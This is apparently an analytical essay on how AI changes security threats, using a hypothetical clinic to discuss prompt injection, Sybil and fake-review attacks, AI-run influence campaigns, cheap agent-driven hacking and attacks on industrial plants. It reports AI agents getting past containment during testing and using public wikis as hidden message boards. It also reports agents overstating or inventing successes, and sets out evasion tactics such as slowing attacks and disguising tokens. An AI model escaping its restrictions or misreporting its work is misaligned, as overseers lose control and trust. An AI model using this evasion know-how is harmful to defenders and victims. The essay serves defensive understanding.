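Anthropic's browser results give some reason for optimism. In an earlier test, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment had a success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% once Anthropic had added its improved safeguards. For Opus 5, the company reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a very good result, but Anthropic sells the model and ran the test itself. The result is also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% on scenarios of the same kind, and it can't show how the model would do against a better attacker.

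OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, goes further in his post on Opus 5 and calls prevention impossible in the general case, though he agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that the research he linked to was about jailbreaks, and that a future model might not mix trusted and untrusted text in one stream. The objection is reasonable, because the argument about mixing text applies to current models, and nobody has shown that every possible design must share the weakness.

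Separating the streams would not solve the whole problem, though. A database can store a visitor's name without evaluating it as a request, but the assistant has to let the patient's note influence what it does, or there is no point in reading it. Whether a request in the note is legitimate depends as much on the clinic's policies as on where the words came from.

A clinic can get close to a complete solution for a narrow job, because it can list in advance every action that a note should be able to trigger. It can't do this for a general assistant that reads all its email and decides what to do. David C suggests that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already central to many websites and few owners had protected them. Safer defaults became normal only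 after a decade of break-ins, and he fears that companies are now adding language models to their software with as little protection.

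## Manipulating platforms through accounts, ratings and content

A rival who wants the clinic's patients could post false ratings on the map service where patients rate their doctors, without touching the clinic's website or AI assistant. The map service lets any account post a rating and uses the ratings to decide which clinic to list first. If the rival opens a few accounts in invented names and gives the clinic one star from each, the clinic moves down the list. The rival doesn't need to steal a password or exploit a flaw, because the map service handles every rating as its developers intended.

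Other platforms similarly count what accounts follow, share, search for and report, and use the totals to rank results, recommend videos or hide posts that attract complaints. The totals are informative only if each account represents a person, so someone who runs enough Sybil accounts can change them as they like.

### One party, many names

*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft, is the standard analysis of the problem. It examines peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share a job such as storing files. These systems keep copies of a file on several computers so that one bad machine can't destroy it. But if one machine can pose as several, the same party may end up holding every copy.

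If a newcomer to such a system claims to be ten people, the system can test the claim by giving each identity a task that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute. It has to set all ten tasks at once, or one computer could do them in turn. Even then, a newcomer whose computer is ten times as powerful as the weakest one the system admits can pass as ten people. A harder task would stop that newcomer but also exclude everyone with a weak computer.

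If the system instead asks existing members to vouch for newcomers, a party that controls as many identities as the rules require for vouching can approve any number of others. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having about the same resources.

A map service has a central operator that could certify users, but it usually checks only that a new user has an email address or a phone number, and one person can have several of each. A phone-number check delayed Mythos 5 only until it found an email provider that didn't require one. People also abuse AI companies' one-per-person offers. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that attackers were registering accounts automatically, partly to exploit free trials of the best models.

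### How many false ratings it takes

If a clinic has *n* genuine ratings with an average of *m* stars, and an attacker adds *k* false ratings of *r* stars each, the new average is (*nm* + *kr*)/(*n* + *k*). To move the average to a target *t*, the attacker needs *k* = *n*(*m* − *t*)/(*t* − *r*) false ratings. If a clinic has 40 ratings averaging 4.5, seven false one-star ratings would bring its average below 4.0, since 40 × 0.5/3 is about 6.7.

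The map service could defend itself by giving less weight to ratings from new accounts. The last column of the table covers the case where each of those ratings counts for a tenth of one from an established account, and all 40 genuine ratings come from established accounts.

| Attacker's aim | False ratings needed, equal weights | False ratings needed, new accounts count a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Push a clinic from 4.5 to below a rival's 4.4 | 2 | 12 |
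| Push a clinic from 4.5 to below 4.0 | 7 | 67 |
| Lift a clinic from 3.0 to 4.5 | 120 | 1,200 |

Damaging a good average is much easier than repairing a bad one, because a one-star rating is three stars below a target of 4.0, while a five-star rating is only half a star above a target of 4.5. A ranking is even easier to change, since two ratings that barely move the clinic's average are enough to put the rival first.

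Weighting works less well than the table suggests, because real patients have new accounts too. If half of the 40 genuine ratings came from new accounts, 37 false ratings, rather than 67, would pull the average below 4.0. The service would also largely ignore the ratings of 20 honest people. Once the false accounts count as established, the protection ends and the attacker again needs only seven false ratings.

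The number of one-star ratings needed grows with the number of ratings the target already has. A hotel with 40,000 ratings would require 6,667 one-star ratings for the same drop, which somebody would probably notice. An operator with 100,000 established accounts could do more damage by posting seven ratings on each of 14,000 small businesses, where few owners would have the means to investigate.

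### Making the accounts look real

Seven accounts may be enough against a clinic, but a political campaign may need thousands, and each has to look like it belongs to a real person. If an operator ran them all from one computer, the platform would soon remove them, because they would share a device and a network address. A phone farm avoids this by spreading the accounts over many phones. In a cloud phone farm, the operator rents phones, or software that imitates them, in a data centre and controls them remotely.

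In November 2026 Google described a contractor that was building a platform to run more than 100,000 accounts this way. Help Net Security reports that, before pushing campaign messages, new accounts were to go through an automated "aging" period in which language models imitated ordinary scrolling and browsing. The contractor's prompts showed that it planned to sell the platform to its own government and to foreign clients. A model can presumably give each account interests that suit its invented owner, whereas thousands of copies of a simple scrolling script would leave similar traces.

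The operator then needs content for the accounts to post. In August, Google investigated another platform, built to run entire influence campaigns about regional politics in European and Middle Eastern countries. The platform instructed its models to imitate the way local people write, including their slang, and to make deliberate typing errors. It also added grain and uneven lighting to generated images to make them look like phone snapshots. Moderators used to recognise foreign networks partly by their awkward grammar and copied text, and these instructions remove both clues with little effort.

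Coordination makes a few posts look like a public reaction. A pro-Russian operation called Matryoshka or Operation Overload uses two groups of false accounts on X and Bluesky, according to the European Union's diplomatic service. One group publishes a forged video or newspaper page and the other reposts it, so the story appears to have several sources. Jauns.lv's *Viltus ekspertu citāti un zagti mediju logo* adds that researchers at Clemson University found the network's Bluesky accounts posing as real people, including political candidates and university staff. An account that uses a known person's name gets some of that person's reputation even if the account is new. None of this requires AI, although Google suspects the operation of using cloned voices of real journalists in its videos.

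### Reach and removal

The contractor's platform was meant to run 100,000 accounts, but that figure doesn't show how many were in use. X reported finding a larger network, a suspected Chinese bot farm with about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, were posting that AI data centres raise household electricity bills. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X did not say how many people saw the posts or what the other accounts were doing.

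Google removed 19,372 YouTube channels between July and September 2026 that it linked to influence operations in Indonesia, according to JawaPos' *Google Hapus 19.372 Kanal YouTube Terkait Operasi Pengaruh di Indonesia*. The channels praised the Indonesian government, and some attacked its critics. We can infer from the number of channels that operators can create accounts in bulk, but not whether AI ran the accounts or whether anybody watched.

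In June, OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT users, apparently in China, who were producing comments and cartoons for false accounts on X. One group focused on data centres, and Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* notes that its illustrations match those X later found. The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* reports that OpenAI placed both operations in Category 1 of its Breakout Scale, which means their posts hardly spread beyond their own accounts. OpenAI's lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, said that they had joined an existing debate. This also makes any effect hard to measure, since many Americans were already worried about electricity prices.

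Investigators can describe only the networks they catch, which may be the clumsier ones. Still, the published cases fit Google's view in May that AI had given influence operations no "breakthrough capabilities". By November Google had high confidence that the operators were using language models routinely, but routine use doesn't imply a larger audience. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) likewise accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they change public opinion.

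An AI system would also need to keep its accounts from being suspended. De Wolfe reports in *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over manipulation attempts* that X told British MPs it had suspended more than 800 million accounts in one year for manipulation, although it has only about 300 million monthly users. Its representative was "quite confident" that the remaining accounts were authentic, but the bot farm of 200,000 accounts suggests that he was too confident.

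The more often a platform removes false accounts, the more of them an operator who has to age accounts must open. If the platform removes 2% every day and ageing takes 30 days, about 55% of the accounts survive that long (0.98³⁰), so an operator who wants 100,000 aged accounts has to open about 183,000. Keeping the number steady then takes almost 3,700 new accounts a day. If the platform removes 10% a day, the operator has to open about 2.4 million accounts to begin with. Automated browsing could help the operator mainly by lowering the removal rate.

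### What a persuasion test measures

AI systems can be persuasive once they have somebody's attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

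The elite debaters among the human persuaders included four world champions. They chose the proposals, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
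|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among participants who had at first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people, depending on the group. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

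Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A false account posing as a pensioner in Leeds would have to give up that advantage to stay believable, because answering every message instantly with 300 words of statistics would give it away. It might still argue about as well as a coached champion, and one operator could run thousands of such accounts at once.

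The participants had agreed to take part and stayed for the conversation, whereas a stranger on a platform has to get people's attention first. Suppose 100,000 accounts each write to 20 people a day, and one recipient in 1,000 stays for a full conversation, giving 2,000 conversations a day. If each conversation moves one person's opinion by 13 points, the average opinion in a country of ten million adults moves by less than a tenth of a point in a month, even if the effect lasts and nobody is counted twice. The response rate is invented, and a rate ten times higher would give a result ten times larger. In this calculation, persuasion can matter far less than reach, and the platform would probably notice two million unsolicited messages a day.

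Unlike false accounts, chatbots have a large audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, sometimes about politics. An outsider might therefore try to influence what the chatbots read. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence examined 31,739 answers that four AI services gave to questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that the answers contained 4,531 citations of sources the study classed as hostile. Only 44 of these, or 1%, led to the Pravda network, which publishes Russian propaganda in enormous quantities. The services more often cited long-established sources such as Russia's foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik.

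Publishing in bulk helped Pravda little in this study. The language of the question had a much larger effect. In Latvia, 34.6% of answers in Russian cited at least one hostile source, compared with 4% in Latvian. The study did not show that the answers changed anyone's vote.

Changed opinions may also be the wrong measure of whether an operation worked. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, argue that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. Jackson interviewed two Clemson researchers whose team had followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. Someone who searches for a story may not believe it, but the search takes up their time and may lead search engines and journalists to treat the story as important. Experiments that measure agreement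 before and after a conversation would not detect these effects.

### Messages on public wikis

AI agents can damage a platform even when nobody is trying to influence its readers. Public wikis let visitors edit their pages, assuming that they want to improve them. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, which had got past restrictions meant to contain them during testing, had modified other organisations' websites. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the agents used public wiki pages as makeshift message boards, which people later had to clean up.

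OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about its models' activity. That total includes cases in which agents bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials, so the number of affected wikis could be much smaller. The wiki edits differ from those cases because open wikis allow users to save text on their pages.

The agents had apparently found the pages useful for leaving text that other agents could read. A wiki keeps old versions of its pages, so an editor can undo such a change in seconds, but a volunteer has to notice it first. A site could require an account with some history to edit, but that would turn away many of the newcomers who correct a spelling mistake and later become regular contributors.

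### Tying an account to one person

A platform can require official identification, so that a person with one passport can open only one account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks entirely. In practice, somebody has to check, often in person, that nobody registers twice, which is slow and expensive for a large service. The authority also has to detect and cancel lost and stolen identities.

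Identity checks also have drawbacks for users. Criminals could steal the platform's copies of their passports, and people without papers could not join. Anyone who needs to write under another name would have to trust the platform to keep their real name secret. The Chinese group that OpenAI banned for its data-centre posts also attacked dissidents and posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States. Identity checks might have stopped the group from posing as immigrants, but they would also have created a list that could expose real dissidents.

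Proof-of-personhood schemes try to establish that an account belongs to one human being without revealing which one. An issuer checks that a person has not registered before, for example by scanning their irises or by having everyone attend simultaneous meetings. It then puts a credential on the person's phone. When the person joins a map service, the phone uses the credential to produce a code that stays the same for that service but differs for every other. The service can reject a second account with the same code, but it doesn't learn the person's name and can't match the code with one from another site.

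Such a scheme would force the contractor to find 100,000 willing or deceived people instead of 100,000 rented phones. Some people would sell their credentials, particularly if they were poor and had little use for them, so false accounts would become more expensive but wouldn't disappear. The scheme also requires trusting the issuer, which could create credentials for people who don't exist. People can't change their irises the way they can replace a stolen password, and some can't or won't have them scanned.

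A credential also doesn't show who is using the account at a given moment. A patient may want her agent to post a review she dictated, but a seller's agent can use the same permission to post a thousand reviews. Tang and Saadé recommend tracing agents separately across services and recording what each is authorized to do. That could help a platform tell the two agents apart, if the seller's agent identifies itself honestly.

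Rate limits don't require users to provide personal information. The map service might accept one rating per account per day, which few patients would notice. But 100,000 accounts could still post 100,000 ratings a day. A limit on each account does little to stop someone who can cheaply open more, so it works best with something that makes accounts expensive.

Platforms can use network analysis to look for accounts that behave as a group. These accounts may rate the same ten businesses within an hour, or have many links to one another and few to anyone else. More convincing posts don't hide this pattern, because accounts in one campaign eventually have to promote the same things. An operator can make the pattern harder to detect by spreading the activity over weeks and mixing in unrelated posts or ratings, but then each account achieves less.

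Real people also act in groups. If the clinic cancels a day's appointments without warning, twenty angry patients may give it one star that evening, and a detector could mistake them for a bot farm. A detector that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of X's 300 million monthly users would flag 300,000 people. Even if it also caught all 200,000 accounts in the farm, 60% of the accounts it flagged would belong to real users. A platform can reduce the harm by giving suspicious ratings less weight while it investigates, and by letting people appeal before it closes their accounts. The platform also has to monitor whom its users contact and when, which reduces their privacy even if it never learns their names.

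The map service may not need to identify the people who leave ratings. The clinic could send each patient a single-use link after an appointment, and the service could give more weight to ratings submitted through those links. Each false rating would then require a real appointment. But the clinic would have to send links to all patients, including those whose appointments it had cancelled.

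## What attacks cost, how far they scale and how they are noticed

Single-use rating links help the clinic by making each false rating more expensive. Cost also protects the clinic from break-ins, because skilled attackers are scarce and can usually find richer targets. Whether cheap AI agents remove that protection depends on how much an attack costs and how much money it brings in.

### When an attack pays

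An attack is profitable on average if the chance of success, *p*, times the value of a success, *V*, exceeds the cost of an attempt, *c*. The value is what the attacker nets from selling the stolen data or collecting a ransom. A target must therefore be worth more than *c*/*p* to justify an attack.

Suppose a skilled attacker's time is worth $500 a day, and attacking a clinic takes two days and succeeds half the time. Each attempt costs $1,000, so the clinic has to be worth more than $2,000 to the attacker. Even a clinic worth $3,000 would usually be safe, because the attacker can make only about a hundred attempts a year and will pick the most valuable targets. Someone with AI agents doesn't have to choose, because the agents can attack many sites at once, so each site has to be worth only the small cost of attacking it.

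### A hundred companies for about $5,000

In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for copies of Cairn that users had accidentally left open to view. Cairn is a free program that divides a problem among AI agents, which share their results on a common board. Fagerland found about two dozen copies that hackers were using and could watch the attacks as they happened. Reuters examined the records of the busiest hacker, a Chinese speaker, and reported in The Business Times that the victims included the farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins.

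The campaign began on 25 September and targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker described the preferred methods in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents looked for a way to run commands on each server, then tried to install a webshell so they could return. By mid-October they had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100. A successful attack took about 23 hours. A person working eight-hour days for the same three weeks would have had time for about seven such attacks, though an expert might work faster.

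Some attacks required persistence and ingenuity. When the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, they searched digital records for the company's other systems and found a control panel open to the internet. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had made its server run their commands.

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of model access, which is roughly $4 per attempt and, since about 8% of attempts succeeded, $50 per breach. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) cites similar figures from NorForge's own report, with an average cost of about $5 per job, including failed and abandoned ones, and an average success rate of about 10% across the groups it studied. The agents apparently used the cheap model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash inside Anthropic's Claude Code program. But TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over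 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the $50 is an estimate, since nobody has seen the hacker's bill.

The estimate also leaves out the hacker's labour, the servers that ran 14 Cairn control panels, and the cost of turning access into money. The number of breaches could be too high, because according to iXBT, The Next Web could not confirm all of them, and agents sometimes report successes that never happened. The table shows how much these gaps matter. Its first row uses the invented figures for a human attacker, and its third adds an invented $20,000 for everything except the model.

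| Case | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Least a target must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person, two days' work | $1,000 | 50% | $2,000 |
| Cairn campaign, model use only | $4 | 8% | $50 |
| Cairn campaign with $20,000 of other costs | $21 | 8% | $250 |
| Cairn campaign, model use only, if half the breaches were false | $4 | 4% | $100 |

Even if the estimate is far off, a target worth a few hundred dollars would justify an attempt. The breached sites may not have been worth that much. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker stole. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the breached site held only product-support information. Cummins was investigating a report about a supplier's website. Fagerland thinks the hacker wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems for later use. If so, the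 hacker may not have earned anything from the campaign yet.

Other attackers have stolen data they could sell. The Business Times reports that in September the security company Gambit Security documented agent-driven breaches at 25 companies and the theft of at least 600,000 credit-card records, an average of at least 24,000 per company. Even at an assumed price of ten cents a record, the average breach would bring in at least $2,400, although one large victim could account for most of the total.

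Selling stolen data and access still takes contacts and time. If agents make break-ins cheap, the need for both may become the main limit on criminals' income. That would give the clinic some protection, but an intruder who can't sell its records could still lock its files and demand a ransom.

### How much work is left for people

People supervised an earlier campaign much more closely. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding flaws, testing stolen credentials and sorting data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to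 four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack.

The spies persuaded Claude to help by posing as security company employees running defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. It mostly used ordinary, freely available testing tools, so the group needed few new methods.

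Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The spies had to check its results, and such checking limits how far a campaign can grow. If the Cairn hacker had spent ten minutes on each of 1,200 sites, the checking alone would have taken 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work.

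The Cairn agents may have needed less checking because of their goal. An agent can often test whether a server has run its command, but it would have more trouble judging whether a stolen document matters to a foreign government. The targets also differed in value. To a spy, an attack on a ministry can be worth an hour of supervision, but an hour of skilled work could cost more than a small shop's data would bring in.

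Testing credentials suits agents for the same reason, because a password either works or it doesn't. In the six-hour credential-harvesting campaign that Google described in September 2026, the agents followed prewritten instruction files, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. They also changed their network addresses without anyone's help.

AI may also let people with little skill work on this scale. Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide* describes a Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical ability who used several commercial AI models. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker compromised more than 600 FortiGate security devices in over 55 countries. Ampcus Cyber sells security services, so its account of how much the attacker depended on AI deserves some caution.

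### Who pays for the computing

An attacker can open a paid account with an AI company, but the company can see how the account uses its model and close it. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, or about 16 a week. Attackers can open replacement accounts, and Google reported in May that some register them automatically.

Others buy accounts from criminals. Google saw more buyers and more sellers in 2026, and the average advertised price more than doubled, as Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports. The price increase despite more sellers suggests that demand grew faster than supply. Bans may have contributed to the increase by making working accounts harder to keep, though more valuable models could also have raised prices.

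An attacker can avoid accounts by downloading a model and running it on their own computers or somebody else's. Running a model on a hijacked server also avoids commercial providers' monitoring, according to Infobae's *La IA automatiza el cibercrimen* (2026). ITPro reports that a China-linked group that attacked medical facilities in the United States hosted its own model in cloud systems it had broken into.

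Thieves also steal access to commercial models, a crime known as LLMjacking. They take a company's key or break into its cloud account, and the company gets the bill. Help Net Security reports that in cases Google's Mandiant handled in 2026, fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and the worst reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. Underground shops resell this access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

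A stolen API key can cost a small company a great deal of money. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that in February somebody allegedly obtained the Gemini key of a team of three developers in Mexico and ran up a bill of about $82,000 in two days. The team normally paid about $180 a month for AI services.

Even an organisation that studies dangerous AI can miss the theft of an access key. METR (2026) reports that an attacker found one of its agent systems and prompted an agent to reveal the key it used to reach a model provider. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free. The heavy use did not stand out because METR's staff were used to running huge tests and seeing spurious error messages.

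The same amount would pay for 120 campaigns like the Cairn hacker's, or about 144,000 attempts in total. The thief may have used the credits for something else, but the comparison shows how little stolen access an attacker needs. A thief who uses stolen credits still gives up the money they could have made by selling them. Stolen credits also make the attacker harder to identify, because the provider's records lead to the victim's account. Closing that account interrupts the victim's work.

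### What a ban can buy

If a provider closes an attacker's account, the attacker can switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once it is public. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, then run it privately and remove its safeguards. How much a ban hinders an attacker therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

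The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before it. On longer attacks in cyber ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

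The result for longer attacks is less certain because AISI used only a few ranges. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated what the open-weight models could do, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. If so, the true lag could be a little shorter.

On these figures, a ban can keep an attacker from a given level of skill for about half a year. The lag may be longer for the most difficult work. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in ability in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, equally capable open-weight models would have appeared between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match that jump. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on the browser flaws in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained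 far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits.

Banning an attacker's account does little to prevent simple break-ins, because cheaper models are already good enough for them. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. An attacker who loses a Claude account could switch to the cheaper model and pay less for the same easy job.

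Defenders can use any delay to find their own weaknesses. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* reports that Fagerland recommends companies test everything they have online with the same kind of agents attackers use. At about $5 a test, even a clinic could afford this, but repairs cost much more, and the clinic's only technician comes once a week. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) reports that Bank of America assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos and other leading models had found.

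Bans can also make attacks harder to investigate. Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 espionage campaign because the spies were using its model. If a banned group moves to a downloaded model, no provider has a record of its requests, and defenders have to rely on what they can see in their own systems.

### Fast and noisy

Attacks by AI systems often leave visible signs. Google says current attack programs, including ARTEX and Cairn, "trade stealth for velocity". They leave recognisable identifiers and traces in their code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google's security team uses rules based on behaviour and the volume of activity to detect ARTEX. Speed can also reveal an agent. At the peak of the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude carried out several operations per second, far faster than a person could.

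Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam recommends watching for unfamiliar tools, unusual access to data and sudden changes in activity. This can expose an intruder who has a valid login, if the organisation knows what normal activity looks like. METR's experience suggests that it works less well where normal activity is erratic.

Defenders also miss attacks because the traffic comes from a reputable source. The agents in Google's credential-harvesting case worked from the cloud systems of a company they had broken into, so their requests came from that company's legitimate addresses. They could also change addresses to stay below a filter's limit on requests from a single address.

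Many organisations also have nobody who reads their alerts every day. A clinic's server might record 23 hours of strange requests on a Friday, and its technician might not look at the log until the following Thursday. Realtid says the Cairn campaign was discovered only because the hacker had left the control panels open. Google also found exploit_agent on an exposed server. Investigators may therefore know mostly about careless attackers, which would make agents' attacks look noisier and easier to catch than they are.

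Google expects the attacks to become harder to detect. In mid-November it also forecast sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, or by May 2027 at the latest. Google sells security services and may be too pessimistic about the date, but attackers could fairly easily make their attacks somewhat harder to detect. They can change a program's telltale identifiers once defenders publish them. An agent can also slow down cheaply, because it uses no tokens while it waits. If an attacker spread a 23-hour attack over ten days, the model would cost about the same, and the agents could work on other sites in the meantime. The main risk to the attacker is that the owner installs a fix or a stolen credential expires before the attack finishes.

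Some attackers already try to blend in. Help Net Security reports that the suspected North Korean group that tampered with Claude Code's settings files also created GitHub access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot. Anyone reviewing a list of tokens could easily have mistaken them for part of an ordinary AI assistant.

Failed attempts are harder to hide. Agents often succeed by trying many things, and each wrong password or blocked request gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. To lower the risk of detection, an agent has to make fewer attempts, so it will complete fewer attacks unless it also becomes more skilful.

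Many criminals will have little reason to make that effort. Someone who attacks 1,200 shops at $4 each loses almost nothing when one of them notices, whereas a spy could lose months of work. Cheap mass attacks, the kind a clinic is most likely to face, will probably stay easy to notice for longer than espionage. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, argues in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that defenders can't keep up by hand and will need agents of their own. The clinic may manage with something simpler, such as a filter from its hosting company that blocks suspicious requests automatically. A filter has plenty of time to react in twenty-three hours, even if the technician isn't due until Thursday.

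## From breaking in to disrupting essential services

An intruder can take complete control of a clinic's server and still disrupt the clinic for only a few days. If the intruder deletes every appointment in the calendar on a Sunday night, the doctors can still see whoever turns up on Monday, and the receptionist can write names on paper until a technician restores the calendar from a backup.

To cause lasting harm to an essential service, an intruder who has gained access must also control the machines the service depends on and know the process well enough to give them damaging commands. Staff must have no good way to run the service by hand, and the damage has to persist after repairs.

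| Service | Machines an intruder would have to control | What the intruder would have to know | What people can fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Equipment that opens and closes circuit breakers | Which breakers matter, and how the grid reroutes power | Crews who close breakers by hand |
| Water | Pumps, valves and chemical dosing | How long the tanks last, and which readings staff check | Stored water, and pumps with manual switches |
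| Health care | Patient records, laboratory and appointment systems | Which systems doctors can't treat patients without | Paper records, and other hospitals |
| Payments | Systems that record and settle transfers | How banks check their accounts against each other | Cash, other banks' cards, and later settlement |

In December 2015, intruders who had spent at least six months inside the networks of Ukrainian power companies opened breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also sabotaged the devices that let control rooms command the substations. The intruders had access to the right machines and knew the process, but they couldn't stop staff from driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours.

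A company may also shut down its own service when intruders have reached only its office computers. In May 2021 criminals locked office systems at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution. British operators similarly took government services offline over PHP2Shell. An AI agent could therefore interrupt a service without access to industrial equipment, though the owner would largely decide how long the interruption lasted.

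### Office computers and plant controllers

An office network stores and moves information, while an industrial control system measures and changes physical things. At a waterworks, a sensor reports the level in a tank. A small computer called a programmable logic controller compares the reading with a set level and starts or stops a pump. Operators watch the readings on a screen and can change the set level.

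Plant equipment often stays in use for decades, and its owners can't easily restart it to install a patch. Many older controllers carry out any correctly formed command from a machine on their network without requiring a credential, so an intruder who reaches one may find it easier to control than an email account. But companies often put barriers between the office and the plant, and the right command is hard to choose. A controller may hold thousands of numbered settings, and an intruder can't tell from the number alone whether a setting controls the chlorine dose or a warning lamp. Many plants also have separate safety equipment that no network command can override, such as a valve that opens mechanically when the pressure gets too high.

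These differences probably make trial and error less effective for an agent. A wrong command to a web server usually produces an error message within a second. At a plant, the effect may take an hour to appear, and it may bring an engineer to the control room. An agent could do better by first reading the manuals and diagrams on the office network, which it can do much faster than a person.

### An attack on a simulated plant

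AISI, which built The Last Ones, also has an industrial range called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In AISI's first paper on the range, the best models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

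If the seven steps were equally hard and independent, that result would imply a success rate of about 84% per step, compared with 98.4% for the same version on The Last Ones. The industrial steps therefore seem harder, though AISI may have divided that attack into bigger steps. With only ten attempts, the true completion rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

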